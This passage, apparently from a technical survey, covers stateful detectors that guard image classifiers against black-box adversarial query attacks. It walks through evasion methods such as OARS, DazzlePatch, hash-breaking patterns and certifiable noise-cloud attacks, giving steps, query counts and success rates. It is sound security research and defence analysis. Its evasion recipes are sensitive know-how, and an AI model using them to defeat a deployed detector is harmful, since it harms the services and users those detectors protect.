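| Attack | Queries, unmodified | Queries, OARS against Blacklight | Increase | Success with OARS |
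|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | About 810 | 1,585 | 2 times | 96% |
| HSJA | About 1,010 | 1,573 | 1.6 times | 86% |
| QEBA | About 900 | 1,324 | 1.5 times | 97% |
| Boundary Attack | About 630 | 2,819 | 4.5 times | 99% |
| SurFree | About 100 | 149 | 1.5 times | 83% |
| Square | About 17 | 206 | 12 times | 93% |

Square has the largest relative increase but still needs only about 200 queries. At Google Cloud Vision's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand queries, even the Boundary Attack would cost about $4. Blacklight's designers estimated that HSJA would take three years if the attacker waited for a daily reset after each refusal. With OARS, HSJA needs no resets, and its 1,573 queries take less than a minute at Google Cloud Vision's limit of 1,800 a minute.

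The attacker also has to choose the search ranges once for each dataset. Feng and colleagues chose them by watching how the attack progressed on one or two images, which took less than 15 minutes and about 1,000 queries. They then used the same ranges for every detector. The attack generally needs more queries when the images are larger or there are more classes.

Spreading out the queries doesn't always slow an attack down. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary HSJA, run on ImageNet without a detector, used an average of 79,622 queries and succeeded 74 percent of the time. The OARS version succeeded every time with an average of 1,909 queries. The two versions may have differed in other settings, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of spacing alone, but it suggests the standard settings were a poor choice for large images.

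The detector refuses few queries once the search has found a good distance. In one NES attack with OARS on an ImageNet picture, Li and colleagues recorded 3,075 queries against Blacklight, of which 97.4 percent passed, so about 80 were refused. PIHA refused about 38 of 2,839 queries.

These refusals matter if they lead to bans. A service that closed an account at every refusal would have closed about 80 accounts during the attack on Blacklight. It would also have noticed the attack early, because in Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected the OARS version of HSJA after an average of seven queries, as soon as it detected the ordinary version. OARS defeats a detector that only refuses individual queries, because it still gets enough answers to finish the attack, but it does not keep an operator from noticing that someone is sending similar images.

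### Stricter thresholds and other ways of comparing images

The March version tested several changes to Blacklight. The simplest was a stricter threshold, under which two images match if they share about 15 of their 50 hash values instead of 26. Accuracy under the best NES setting rose from 6.4 to 66.2 percent on CIFAR-10, but only from 23 to 31 percent on ImageNet. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10 because its probes overlap more. With σ at 0.01, two probes of a CIFAR-10 image still share an estimated quarter of their windows, or about 12 of 50, so with many stored probes some pair will usually reach 15. Two probes of an ImageNet image share an estimated 3 percent.

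Increasing the noise alone did not overcome the stricter threshold on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.05, the probes were far enough apart, but accuracy stayed at 68 percent, probably because the step size was fixed. A step of 0.01 leaves about 29 percent of the windows unchanged, giving 14 or 15 shared hash values, right at the new threshold. An attacker who also adjusts the step size can avoid these matches.

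For the second change, Feng and colleagues replaced Blacklight's pixel hashes with a newly trained similarity encoder. They converted its output into hash codes to keep the search fast. They tested both detectors first with ordinary attacks, then ran the adaptive versions, NESRadial and BoundaryRadial, on the images that had survived the ordinary ones. The table gives the remaining accuracy after each stage.

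| Dataset | What Blacklight compares | No attack | After NES | After NESRadial | After Boundary Attack | After BoundaryRadial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel hashes | 91.6% | 66.2% | 10.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Encoder | 91.7% | 56.8% | 11.0% | 23.8% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet | Pixel hashes | 78.1% | 31.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | Encoder | 77.7% | 67.0% | 44.0% | 62.0% | 55.0% |

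The first row shows how misleading a test with unmodified attacks can be. The ordinary Boundary Attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while BoundaryRadial lowered it to zero.

The encoder on ImageNet was the only change that preserved much accuracy against both adaptive attacks. It did not help on CIFAR-10, where even the ordinary Boundary Attack evaded it on most images. A good encoder may offer more protection on large images, but this result is based on 100 images and two attacks.

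Stricter settings forced attackers to accept more refusals. On CIFAR-10, the detector using pixel hashes refused 32 percent of NESRadial's queries in successful attacks, or about 290 of 900. If the attacker lost an account with each refusal, replacing those accounts would be expensive.

Raising the threshold causes more false alarms. Feng and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of less than 0.2 percentage points, but the loss grows with the number of stored queries. In their model, an innocent query passes with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the chance that two unrelated images match and N is the number of stored queries. If 0.1 percent of innocent queries match a stored query when the store holds 10,000, about 10 percent will when it holds a million. Feng and colleagues ruled out raising the threshold further, so that only 5 of 50 hash values need to agree, because it caused too many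 false alarms.

The attacks also worked against three common perceptual hashes on CIFAR-10. NESRadial reduced accuracy to between 4 and 6 percent with each hash, and BoundaryRadial reduced it to between 14 and 15 percent. As with Blacklight's own hashes, the thresholds that kept false alarms acceptably rare let attackers avoid matches by adding more noise.

### Combining detectors and hiding matches

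In the final version of the paper, Feng and colleagues combined Blacklight with PIHA on CIFAR-10. The two measure similarity in different ways, so a query that gets past one might still match in the other. The combination stopped all six unmodified attacks, including Square, which had sometimes beaten PIHA alone. OARS still beat it:

| Attack with OARS | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both | Queries against both |
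|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% | 1,627 |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% | 205 |
| HSJA | 82% | 76% | 67% | 3,159 |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% | 2,078 |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% | 137 |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 90% | 89% | 2,821 |

Combining the two detectors was at most nine percentage points better than using the more effective one alone. The attacker doesn't need to know that there are two, because the search finds a distance that evades both. Enough noise to evade the stricter detector will usually evade the other too.

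A detector that bans accounts after far fewer than 50 similar queries would raise too many false alarms. If someone solved that problem, an attacker could either spread an ordinary attack over many accounts or use OARS on fewer. The better option depends on how many queries each account can send before a ban and how many extra queries OARS needs.

An operator could also try to hide the match. Wang and colleagues suggest returning the answer stored for the earlier, similar query instead of refusing. Innocent users would usually get a correct label, and the attacker would learn nothing new about the classifier.

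Returning a stored answer for a matching query hides the match poorly if the service returns probabilities. Two different images rarely get the same probabilities to several decimal places, so identical answers would reveal a match as clearly as a refusal. A service that returns only labels hides it better, since similar images usually have the same label. But an attacker who has found two nearby images with different labels could, after a reset, send one and then the other. If the second now gets the first one's label, the two images match. These tests are slow, so stored answers would at least make the binary search take much longer.

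### What the attack depends on

OARS works only if the detector reacts visibly to each match and the attacker can tolerate dozens or hundreds of refusals. The attacker does not need to know the detector's design, its secret salts or the classifier's probabilities, and four of the six tested attacks use only labels.

OARS also needs a distance at which queries no longer match but the classifier's answers still guide the search. Hooda and colleagues' experiments, described in the section on false alarms, show that both detection and the quality of the gradient decline as the noise grows. OARS works when detection declines first. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight stops matching probes at a σ of about 0.01, while the attack still works well at 0.05, so the attacker has a wide range to choose from. The range was much narrower for the encoder on ImageNet. To stop this kind of attack by comparing individual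 queries, a detector would have to match images up to the distance where the classifier's answers stop being useful, without also matching innocent users' pictures.

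## Attacks on what the comparison leaves out

OARS evades a detector by moving queries further apart. Attackers can also exploit how the detector measures distance. To save time, detectors approximate the similarity of two images by comparing, for example, their hash values or encodings. Two images can be similar in the way that matters to the attacker but appear unrelated under this approximation.

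### Intended and computed similarity

Lee and colleagues describe this gap formally. They start from an intended measure of similarity, which takes all the small windows of a fixed size in each of two images and finds the closest pair:

D(x, y) = min d(u, v)

Here u is any window of image x, v is any window of image y, and d is a distance such as ℓ2. Comparing every window with every other is slow, so a detector uses an approximation, D̃, based on a few of the windows. The pair (x, y) is an "(ε, δ)-adversarial example" on the metric if

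D(x, y) ≤ ε but D̃(x, y) ≥ δ

In this definition, ε is a limit on the distance between windows, not the perturbation budget. The approximation fails more badly the further δ exceeds ε.

Sampling alone can produce such a gap. If α pairs of windows tie for the smallest distance, and the detector samples r of the N windows, Lee and colleagues estimate that it misses all of these pairs with probability

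((N − r)/N)^α

With the settings chosen for CIFAR-10, N is about 200 and r is 45. The detector would miss a single matching pair 78 percent of the time, but if there were ten pairs, it would miss all ten only 8 percent of the time. Small changes all over an image leave fewer matching pairs, which helps the attacker. These estimates assume that whenever the detector samples a window in one image, it also samples the matching window in the other. If it sampled the two images independently, it would miss a single pair about 95 percent of the time.

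The intended measure is too loose to serve as a detector. It counts only the closest pair of windows, so two unrelated photographs that both contain a small patch of pure black are at distance zero. Blacklight avoids this by requiring two images to have many windows in common.

### Changing one value in every run

Lee and colleagues attacked Blacklight's comparison to show that the gap matters in practice. The attacker divides the image's sequence of pixel values into consecutive runs of w values, where w is the length of Blacklight's window. In each run, the attacker picks one value at random and adds or subtracts q, the width of a rounding level. The attacker generates a new random pattern for every query. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker can find q and w by trial and error, and that an offset of q/2 still works about 65 percent of the time.

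On CIFAR-10, with w = 20 and q = 50, this changes 154 of the 3,072 values. Some of Blacklight's windows straddle two runs and contain neither run's changed value, but two queries based on the same image should share only about 5 percent of their windows. Blacklight matches two queries only if more than half of their hash values agree, so it should not match these even after thousands of queries. Its weakness is that changing one value in a window gives the window an entirely different hash, so the attack would work even if Blacklight kept every hash value instead of a sample.

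Lee and colleagues applied these patterns to the Boundary Attack and reported that it evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, with the secret salt switched on. Their evidence is one adversarial image, and they don't report a success rate, the number of queries or how much the image was changed. Blacklight's designers had tested a similar attack, the guided transformations described earlier, with an attacker who knew the settings. None of those attempts produced an adversarial example within 100,000 queries.

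In both tests, the altered queries escaped detection. The results differ on whether the attacker can still learn enough from the answers, but the tests were too different for the results to contradict each other. One success on one image is compatible with a low success rate, and Blacklight's designers set the harder goal of producing a particular wrong label.

The earlier attackers also used different patterns, which made every window differ from the same window in all previous queries. After 800 queries, such an attacker has used up every pattern that changes one or two values per run and has to change three. That moves a CIFAR-10 image by 4.2 in ℓ2, compared with 2.4 for one change per run. Lee and colleagues' attacker only has to keep the number of shared windows below the threshold, so one change per run is always enough.

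Image size may matter too. Blacklight's windows are longer on ImageNet, so the attacker changes one value in 50, compared with one in 20 on CIFAR-10. The pattern's ℓ2 length, adjusted for image size, is 0.028 on ImageNet and 0.044 on CIFAR-10, where it takes up most of the usual budget of 0.05. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 the pattern never fits, because each changed value moves by about 0.2. The attacker would have to remove the pattern at the end, and the image might then no longer be misclassified. Lee and colleagues have therefore shown that the attack can work, but not how often.

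### DazzlePatch: a new border for every query

Lee and colleagues' definition fits another attack even better than their own. In DazzlePatch, which Ali and colleagues presented in 2026, all the queries have nearly the same centre but different borders. The closest windows of any two queries are therefore almost identical, while an encoder that summarises the whole image may place the queries far apart. The attack has five steps:

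1. The attacker cuts out the centre of the target picture, which is 160×160 or 170×170 pixels of a 224×224 image, or 51 to 58 percent of its area.
2. For each query, the attacker pastes this centre into a different photograph, called the host.
3. The attacker uses the Square attack to change the centre, by at most ε per value, and chooses the next change using only the answers to queries that did not match.
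4. After the first wrong label, the attacker continues, trying to raise the probability of the wrong class further.
5. After 700 queries, the attacker puts the changed centre back into the original picture.

The queries are far outside the perturbation budget, but the budget applies only to the finished image. That image keeps the original border, and no value in its centre differs from the original by more than ε, so the ℓ∞ distance is at most ε.

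The last step, restoring the original border, can undo the attack. The classifier gave the wrong label when the centre was surrounded by a different photograph, and the original border may contain evidence for the right label, such as the water around a shark. The detector might also match the finished image to an earlier query with nearly the same centre. A larger centre makes the wrong label more likely to survive, but also makes the queries easier for the detector to match.

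Step 4 is meant to give the attacker a margin of safety. Against AdvQDet, a detector that uses an adapted version of the pretrained image model CLIP, one run of the attack succeeded on 21 percent of pictures with this step and 13.5 percent without it. The attacker also tried each change to the centre with three different borders and combined the answers, to make the result depend less on any one host. Because each change takes three queries, a run of 700 queries covers only about 233 different changes.

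The borders have to be real photographs of reasonable quality. When Ali and colleagues used random noise instead, AdvQDet flagged 99.6 percent of the queries and the attack succeeded on only 5 percent of pictures. Meaningless patterns have little effect on the encoder's output, so the comparison depends mostly on the shared centre. With enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures as borders, AdvQDet still flagged 97 percent of queries, compared with 45 percent for photographs from the Open Images collection in a run of the same length. For the main tests, Ali and colleagues used 993 Open Images photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs, choosing similar scenes to make detection easier.

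### Success against AdvQDet and Query Provenance Analysis

Ali and colleagues tested DazzlePatch on 200 ImageNet pictures against AdvQDet and Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), which examines groups of related queries. They repeated the attack from new random starting points on the pictures where it had failed, and counted successes across all runs. For comparison, they ran a version of the Square attack that changes 150 or 170 squares at a time on whole pictures.

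| Detector | Runs | Largest budget | Square: success | Square: queries flagged | DazzlePatch: success | DazzlePatch: queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet | 1 | 0.05 | 14% | 99.7% | 21% | 40.6% |
| AdvQDet | 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 99.7% | 39% | 54.7% |
| AdvQDet | 22 | 0.09 | 49% | 99.7% | 75.5% | 53.0% |
| QPA | 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| QPA | 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 20.1% | 54.5% | 3.5% |
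| QPA | 15 | 0.09 | 96% | 10.7% | 87.5% | 2.6% |

The 75.5 percent success rate against AdvQDet combines results from three budgets. Ali and colleagues' results for each run show that 78 of the 151 successes came at a budget of 0.05, 30 more at 0.07 and 43 at 0.09. At 0.05, the first run succeeded on 42 pictures and the tenth on only one, so further runs at that budget would have added little.

Some of these attacks succeeded without evasion. AdvQDet flagged all but about two of the 700 queries in a Square attack, yet the attack still succeeded on 14 percent of pictures, presumably because one of its first guesses worked. Each new run gives the attacker a few more guesses if the operator has emptied the store of past queries since the last one. If the store is emptied daily, 22 runs would take about three weeks.

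DazzlePatch also causes many matches. In the first run against AdvQDet, the detector flagged about 280 queries per picture, which would be a serious problem for the attacker if matches led to bans. QPA flagged only about 18. Square was more successful than DazzlePatch against QPA but caused about 120 matches, so which attack is better depends on the consequences of a match.

OARS did much worse than either. Its version of Square never succeeded against AdvQDet, even after five runs, and reached a 7 percent success rate against QPA. AdvQDet answers only the first three queries normally, and OARS uses those to find out how many squares to use. A detector can therefore stop OARS completely and still fail to stop a simpler attack that tries to fool the classifier with its first queries.

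DazzlePatch has only been tested against services that return probabilities. An attacker could combine it with a label-only attack, but Ali and colleagues left that for later work. They also found that randomly cropping images before comparing them reduced DazzlePatch's success rate. The next section covers this defense.

### Ali and colleagues' procedure for testing detectors

Several recent detectors had reported that no OARS attack succeeded against them. Ali and colleagues argue that this is not enough evidence of security, and recommend five tests:

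1. **Measure false alarms.** The designers of AdvQDet had not reported a false positive rate. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, Ali and colleagues found that it matched 99.5 percent of pictures of one speed-limit sign to signs of a different kind. At 0.95, the rate was still 73 percent. AdvQDet answers a match with the earlier query's label, so these users would get the wrong speed limit.
2. **Use an ℓ∞ budget.** Most earlier tests of QPA used ℓ2. Square succeeded against it in 1 percent of attempts at ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and in 32.5 percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.
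3. **Restart the attack** with different random choices, because operators have to empty their stores from time to time.
4. **Try several realistic budgets.**
5. **Design an attack for the detector,** instead of relying on OARS.

The comparison under the second point exaggerates the difference between the two distances. On a 224×224 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 19.4, about twenty times the larger of the two ℓ2 budgets. Much of the increase in success probably came from allowing a bigger change.

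The test of a third detector, GWAD, is more convincing on this point. GWAD compares the directions of the changes from one query to the next. An ordinary Square attack with an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.01 succeeded on 63.8 percent of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and nearly all of the resulting images also met the ℓ2 limit set by GWAD's designers. At 0.05 the attack succeeded on 99.8 percent and GWAD flagged 0.7 percent of the queries, so Ali and colleagues saw no need to test DazzlePatch on GWAD.

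The procedure does not include the number of matches an attacker accumulates. Without that number, an operator can't tell whether banning accounts would make a successful attack too expensive.

### Mixing frequencies

An attacker can change an image's frequencies instead of its individual pixels. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad shapes and fast ones for fine detail. The attack in *F-mixup*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, relies on the fact that natural images have most of their energy in the slow waves and that classifiers use fine detail people hardly notice. Mixup means blending two inputs, and f-mixup blends their waves.

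A single wave extends across the whole image, so changing its strength alters almost every pixel. By the earlier estimates, adding a slow wave with a height of 0.03 would change about four fifths of Blacklight's windows on a CIFAR-10 image. That is enough to prevent a match, although the ℓ2 distance is only about 1.2.

A 2022 version of the attack combines the mixing with HSJA, and its designers proposed it as a way to evade Blacklight. When Lee and colleagues tested it, Blacklight's detection rate was 87 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91 percent on ImageNet, compared with 100 and 98 percent for ordinary HSJA. The paper's definition of this rate is unclear (see the section on false alarms), and the test covered only the first 50 queries of each attack and didn't measure whether the attacks succeeded. The results suggest that mixing hides some queries but leaves most detectable, at least early on.

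A related attack, FastDrop, removes frequency information from the image instead of adding any. *A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* reports that FastDrop needs only a few queries and evades the best detectors of its time. The small number of queries may partly explain why it evades them.

### Certifiable attacks: querying a cloud of noisy images

Adding random noise to each query normally makes the answers less useful. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, avoid this by making the noise part of the question. They look for a whole cloud of noisy images of which at least a share p get the wrong label:

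P[f(x′ + z) ≠ y] ≥ p

Here x′ is the centre of the cloud, z is random noise, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker finds a starting centre. One version distorts the picture until a public network extracts very different features from it. Another starts from a random image and uses binary search to approach the original.
2. The attacker sends 50 noisy copies of the centre, counts the wrong labels and calculates a lower confidence bound, s, for the true share. With p at 10 percent, ten wrong labels out of 50 are enough at 95 percent confidence.
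3. The attacker moves the centre closer to the original. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a move of up to σ · [Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(p)] is certain to keep the share at p or above, provided that s is a true lower bound. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.025, s is 50 percent and p is 10 percent, the centre can move 0.032.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the share is close to p, then draws finished images from the cloud.

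The attack is "certifiable" because the attacker knows the minimum success rate, p, before sending a finished image. In the main tests p was 10 percent, so an attacker might need ten draws on average per success. Raising p requires larger changes to the image. With p at 90 percent and σ at 0.25, the average ImageNet example was at an ℓ2 distance of 87 from the original, more than four times the 19.4 that a budget of 0.05 per value allows.

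Hong and colleagues tested the attack at the default settings on a Blacklight-protected ImageNet classifier with 67.9 percent accuracy. The version that uses a public network reduced accuracy to 1.4 percent, with an average of 148 queries and an ℓ2 change of 13.7. The binary-search version reduced it to zero, but needed 603 queries and a change of 33.1. Blacklight flagged none of the queries in either case.

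The paper compares these results with 16 other attacks, eight of them in both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 version. Blacklight detected each at least 99.9 percent of the time. Square also reduced accuracy to zero, so Hong and colleagues apparently recorded matches without refusing the queries. The comparison therefore does not show which attacks Blacklight would stop.

Lee and colleagues object that the attacker needs to know the cloud of adversarial images in advance. They expect existing detectors to flag the repeated, similar queries needed to learn about it. The experiment contradicts this for Blacklight, because the 148 and 603 queries include those used to find the cloud. At a σ of 0.025, two noisy copies share almost none of Blacklight's windows.

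The objection is stronger for detectors that measure distance directly. Two such copies of a CIFAR-10 image are only about 2 apart in ℓ2, well below the threshold of 5.07 for Chen and colleagues' pixel-distance detector. That detector would report a match at an account's 51st query, just after the first batch of 50. The attacker would then have to switch accounts, but could complete a 148-query attack with only three.

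A detector only needs a measure of similarity that the noise does not disrupt. It doesn't need to locate the centre of the cloud, which Hong and colleagues argue would be hard even for a defender who knew the noise distribution. In Lee and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, OARS set the noise for HSJA to a standard deviation of about 4.7 on the 255-point scale against Blacklight and 10 against their own detector, which rounds pixel values more coarsely. Hong and colleagues' default is 6.4. An attacker could add more noise to evade a more tolerant detector, but the noise remains in the finished image, so the change would become easier to see.

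## Detectors built to withstand adaptive attacks

OARS works when an attacker can space queries far enough apart to avoid a match and still get useful answers. A designer can try to prevent this with a better measure of similarity, or look for evidence that remains even when the queries are far apart, such as their order or a trend in the classifier's scores. The reasoning behind the second approach, given in *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023), is that a query can be harmless on its own and still belong to an attack that unfolds over time.

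### AdvQDet: training the encoder on adversarial copies

AdvQDet compares encodings, as Chen and colleagues' detector does, but takes them from CLIP, a much larger network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Wang and colleagues add 20 extra tokens to every picture and train only those, a method called prompt tuning.

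For each ImageNet training picture, they make two randomly altered copies. They then use the encoder's gradient to change each copy by up to 0.031 per pixel value, which gives a second, adversarial pair. The loss for one pair is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the encodings of the two copies, sim is the cosine of the angle between two encodings, and the sum runs over the pictures in the training batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training minimises the average of the loss for the ordinary pair and the loss for the adversarial pair.

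Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one unrelated picture, with a similarity of 0.5. If the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.02. If an adversarial change lowers their similarity to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.31, and training adjusts the tokens to make the copies more similar again. Chen and colleagues trained their encoder only on random alterations, with no adversarial changes.

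In use, AdvQDet reports a match if the similarity to any stored query, from any user, exceeds 0.90 (0.95 for small images). It then returns the stored answer to the earlier query. Wang and colleagues ran seven unmodified attacks on five image datasets, with these averages:

| Detector | Attack success rate | Attacks detected within 3 queries | Within 5 queries | Average queries to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
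| Blacklight | 1% | 49% | 50% | 27.1 |
| PIHA | 5% | 32% | 39% | 51.0 |
| AdvQDet | 0% | 97% | 99% | 2.7 |

Most of these attacks send the unaltered picture first and a starting image second, so AdvQDet could hardly react sooner. But the extra speed matters little against unmodified attacks, since Blacklight stopped nearly all of them too. The detectors differed much more against attacks that used OARS, which succeeded 87 percent of the time on average against Blacklight and 86 percent against PIHA, but never against AdvQDet.

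Wang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own detector. The attacker has a copy of CLIP, or even the finished encoder, and follows each step of the black-box attack with ten steps that push the query's encoding away from those of earlier queries. Similarity stayed high when the attacker used plain CLIP and fell slightly when the attacker used the finished encoder. In both cases at least one of the first five queries matched, which they counted as a successful defence. They note that an attack on the finished encoder took about a hundred times as many queries to converge, but they give no success rate for an attacker who continues after the first match.

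DazzlePatch uses changing borders that alter a picture far more than anything in AdvQDet's training. It later succeeded on 39 percent of pictures at the perturbation budget that Wang and colleagues had used.

### False matches between lookalikes

Wang and colleagues argued that innocent users would hardly suffer from a false match, because they would still get an answer. But that answer can be wrong, as with the speed-limit signs in the previous section. Ali and colleagues checked other kinds of picture too, again at the threshold of 0.90:

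| Picture | Matches with another class |
|---|---|
| Lemon | 6% |
| Killer whale | 18% |
| Great white shark | 58% |
| Chinese sign, speed limit 60 | 85% |
| Basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer | 97% |

The last row compares the cancer with pictures of spots that were not cancerous. A patient whose photograph matched one of those would get the stored answer for a harmless spot.

The training loss may explain these errors. It only requires two copies of a picture to be more similar to each other than to the other pictures in the batch. ImageNet covers 1,000 classes, so a batch of 1,024 pictures contains few lookalikes, and little in the training pushes the similarity of two lookalike skin photographs below 0.90. Ali and colleagues suggest retraining the tokens on the kind of pictures a service receives. They did not test this, and it may also make adversarial copies harder to match.

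AdvQDet also needs more storage and computing power than a small service might expect. Storing encodings of 100 pictures from each of a million users takes 95 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Comparing one query with a million encodings took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card. At that rate, comparing it with all 100 million would take about a quarter of a second, although approximate search methods could reduce this time.

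### Adding up weak similarities

Even when OARS spaces out an attack's queries, each one still resembles earlier ones more than an unrelated photograph would. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), by Li and colleagues, adds up these weak similarities. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than 90 percent of a sample of benign pairs. Linked queries form a group, whose score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

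For example, suppose an attacker sends 40 queries, and each one after the first shares 30 percent of its hash values with the nearest earlier query. None of them comes close to PIHA's threshold, but the 39 links add up to a score of 11.7. Two nearly identical holiday photographs score less than 1 because they form only one link.

QPA then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the highest score is too far above the average to be due to chance. A small neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group. Attack queries tend to fan out from one image, move to a new image and fan out again, while benign queries cluster at random. Without this network, the false positive rate in one set of tests rose from zero to 5.3 percent.

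Across four datasets, OARS succeeded in 4 percent of attempts against QPA, compared with 78 percent against Blacklight and 88 percent against PIHA. The attacks that did better against QPA were mostly those that needed few queries. On CIFAR-10, Square succeeded in 20 percent of attempts and QEBA in 18 percent, because they needed fewer than ten queries on some images. QPA only examines groups of more than 15 queries, and it first detected an attack after about 20 queries on average.

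Li and colleagues tested OARS, which looks for a distance that avoids a match, and random disguises, but did not test an attack designed to break up the groups. Ali and colleagues later ran Square with many squares per query, and it succeeded on 59.5 percent of ImageNet pictures in a single run.

An attacker can also spread queries over many days, because QPA empties its store every 24 hours. Ali and colleagues cite the designers' estimate that this would take 333 days on average. Attacks that need fewer queries would take much less time. In Li and colleagues' own tests, Square needed 346 queries on ImageNet without a detector, and QPA first detected it after about 18. At 18 queries a day, the attack would take about 20 days. Liu and colleagues designed their attack for budgets below 100 queries, so at that rate it might take less than a week. However, they used Blacklight to test it against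 stateful detection, so their results don't show how soon QPA would detect it.

### How one query differs from the next

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore how far apart the queries are and look at the direction of each change. If xᵢ is the current query, the update is δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. Their measure, Delta Similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two successive updates:

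DS = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ ‖δᵢ‖)

It is 1 if the second update continues in the same direction as the first, 0 if the two are perpendicular and −1 if the second reverses the first.

Suppose HSJA sends three probes in a row, x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is a random pattern with thousands of values. The updates between probes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. The patterns are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so the dot product of the two updates is about −‖u₂‖², and each update is about √2 times as long as a pattern. The cosine of the angle between the updates is therefore about −1/2, which corresponds to 120 degrees.

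NES sends x + u₁, x − u₁ and x + u₂, so its updates are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂. The cosine between them is −2/(2√2) = −0.707, an angle of 135 degrees. OARS evades Blacklight by enlarging the patterns u₁ and u₂, but that doesn't change the cosine, because their length cancels out.

Unrelated photographs also average about −0.5, for the same reason as HSJA. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* gives a mean of −0.494 for CIFAR-10. But the values for photographs vary widely (variance 0.148), while those for an attack cluster at one or two points. The wider spread is probably because photographs differ in a few broad respects, such as overall brightness, and so behave less like random patterns in thousands of dimensions.

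Park and colleagues' detector, GWAD, sorts the last 256 values into a histogram with 201 bins and passes the histogram to a small neural network. They trained the network on six attacks, using ten pictures for each. GWAD detected at least 99.4 percent of the sequences from these attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also detected every sequence from QEBA and SurFree, which were not in the training data. However, QEBA is a version of HSJA and sends similar probes.

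With OARS, NES, HSJA and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and Square succeeded in 5 percent of attempts. The false positive rates on innocent pictures were also lower than those of the older detectors:

| Innocent queries | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet pictures | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from the air | 16.92% | – | 1.29% |
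| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

The film frames are the most worrying result, and a fixed camera could be worse. If nothing moves, each frame is the same scene plus random sensor noise, just as each HSJA probe is the same image plus a random pattern, so the cosine would again be −0.5 every time. Changes in light and video compression would make this less exact, but no test used a fixed camera.

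### Attacks aimed at the sequence

Park and colleagues tested attacks designed against GWAD. The most successful one put innocent pictures between the attack queries. GWAD detected every attack with 1.5 innocent pictures per attack query, 80 percent with two, and almost none with ten. At that last ratio, an HSJA attack of 1,000 queries would take 11,000 and cost about $17 at Google Cloud Vision's 2019 price.

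If GWAD monitored all users' queries together, the same thing would happen without any effort from the attacker, because other people's pictures would arrive between the attack queries. An improved version, GWAD+, therefore filters the queries first. It reduces each picture to a 32×32 outline drawing, compares it with the last 100 or so, and passes it on only if it resembles one of them. With ten innocent pictures per attack query, this raised the detection rate to over 99 percent.

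The filter makes GWAD+ depend on similarity between queries again. If an attacker changes the outlines from query to query, for example by pasting the target into different photographs, the filter may discard the attack queries as unrelated. Park and colleagues did not test this.

They also multiplied each of the attacker's random noise patterns by a different factor. This can move the cosine anywhere between −1 and 0, but GWAD still detected over 99 percent of these sequences. Shifting the average of the noise had a larger effect, though GWAD's detection rate stayed at 100 percent for shifts of up to 24 percent of the pixel value range. HSJA still succeeded in 62 percent of attempts at a shift of 30 percent, so a larger shift may help an attacker evade detection.

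The ordinary Square attack was more damaging than any of these attacks, succeeding on 99.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images in Ali and colleagues' test. Square sends random squares of colour instead of random noise, and it was not among the six training attacks. The low success rate of its OARS version is misleading because OARS makes Square change several squares at once, which they found GWAD detects better than the usual single square.

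Ali and colleagues also shortened GWAD's history from 256 values to 16. At the budget of 0.05, GWAD then flagged 36 percent of queries, up from 0.7 percent, but the attack still succeeded 99.5 percent of the time.

### Grouping queries, then testing their scores

Lee and colleagues use similarity only to find suspicious groups of queries. Their detector then looks at the classifier's scores, which tend to drift during an attack because each query builds on earlier answers. The operator always has these scores, even if users see only labels.

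The first phase resembles Blacklight but rounds pixel values more coarsely, with levels 80 wide instead of 50. It also raises a few values by one extra level at random. Each value has at most a 1/w chance of this, where w is the window length, so it affects about one value in every two windows on average. Lee and colleagues call this salted randomized quantization. Even two exact copies can then differ in some windows, so an attacker learns less from a single answer about where the threshold lies.

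For CIFAR-10, the detector samples 45 windows from each image and counts a query as similar if more than 33 of them match earlier ones. For ImageNet, it samples 75 windows and requires more than 7 to match. A similar query joins the group it resembles, and the second phase begins once that group has 15 queries.

That phase takes the label of the group's first query and lists the score for that label across all the queries. The Ljung–Box test then checks whether each score helps to predict later ones. Its statistic is

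Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

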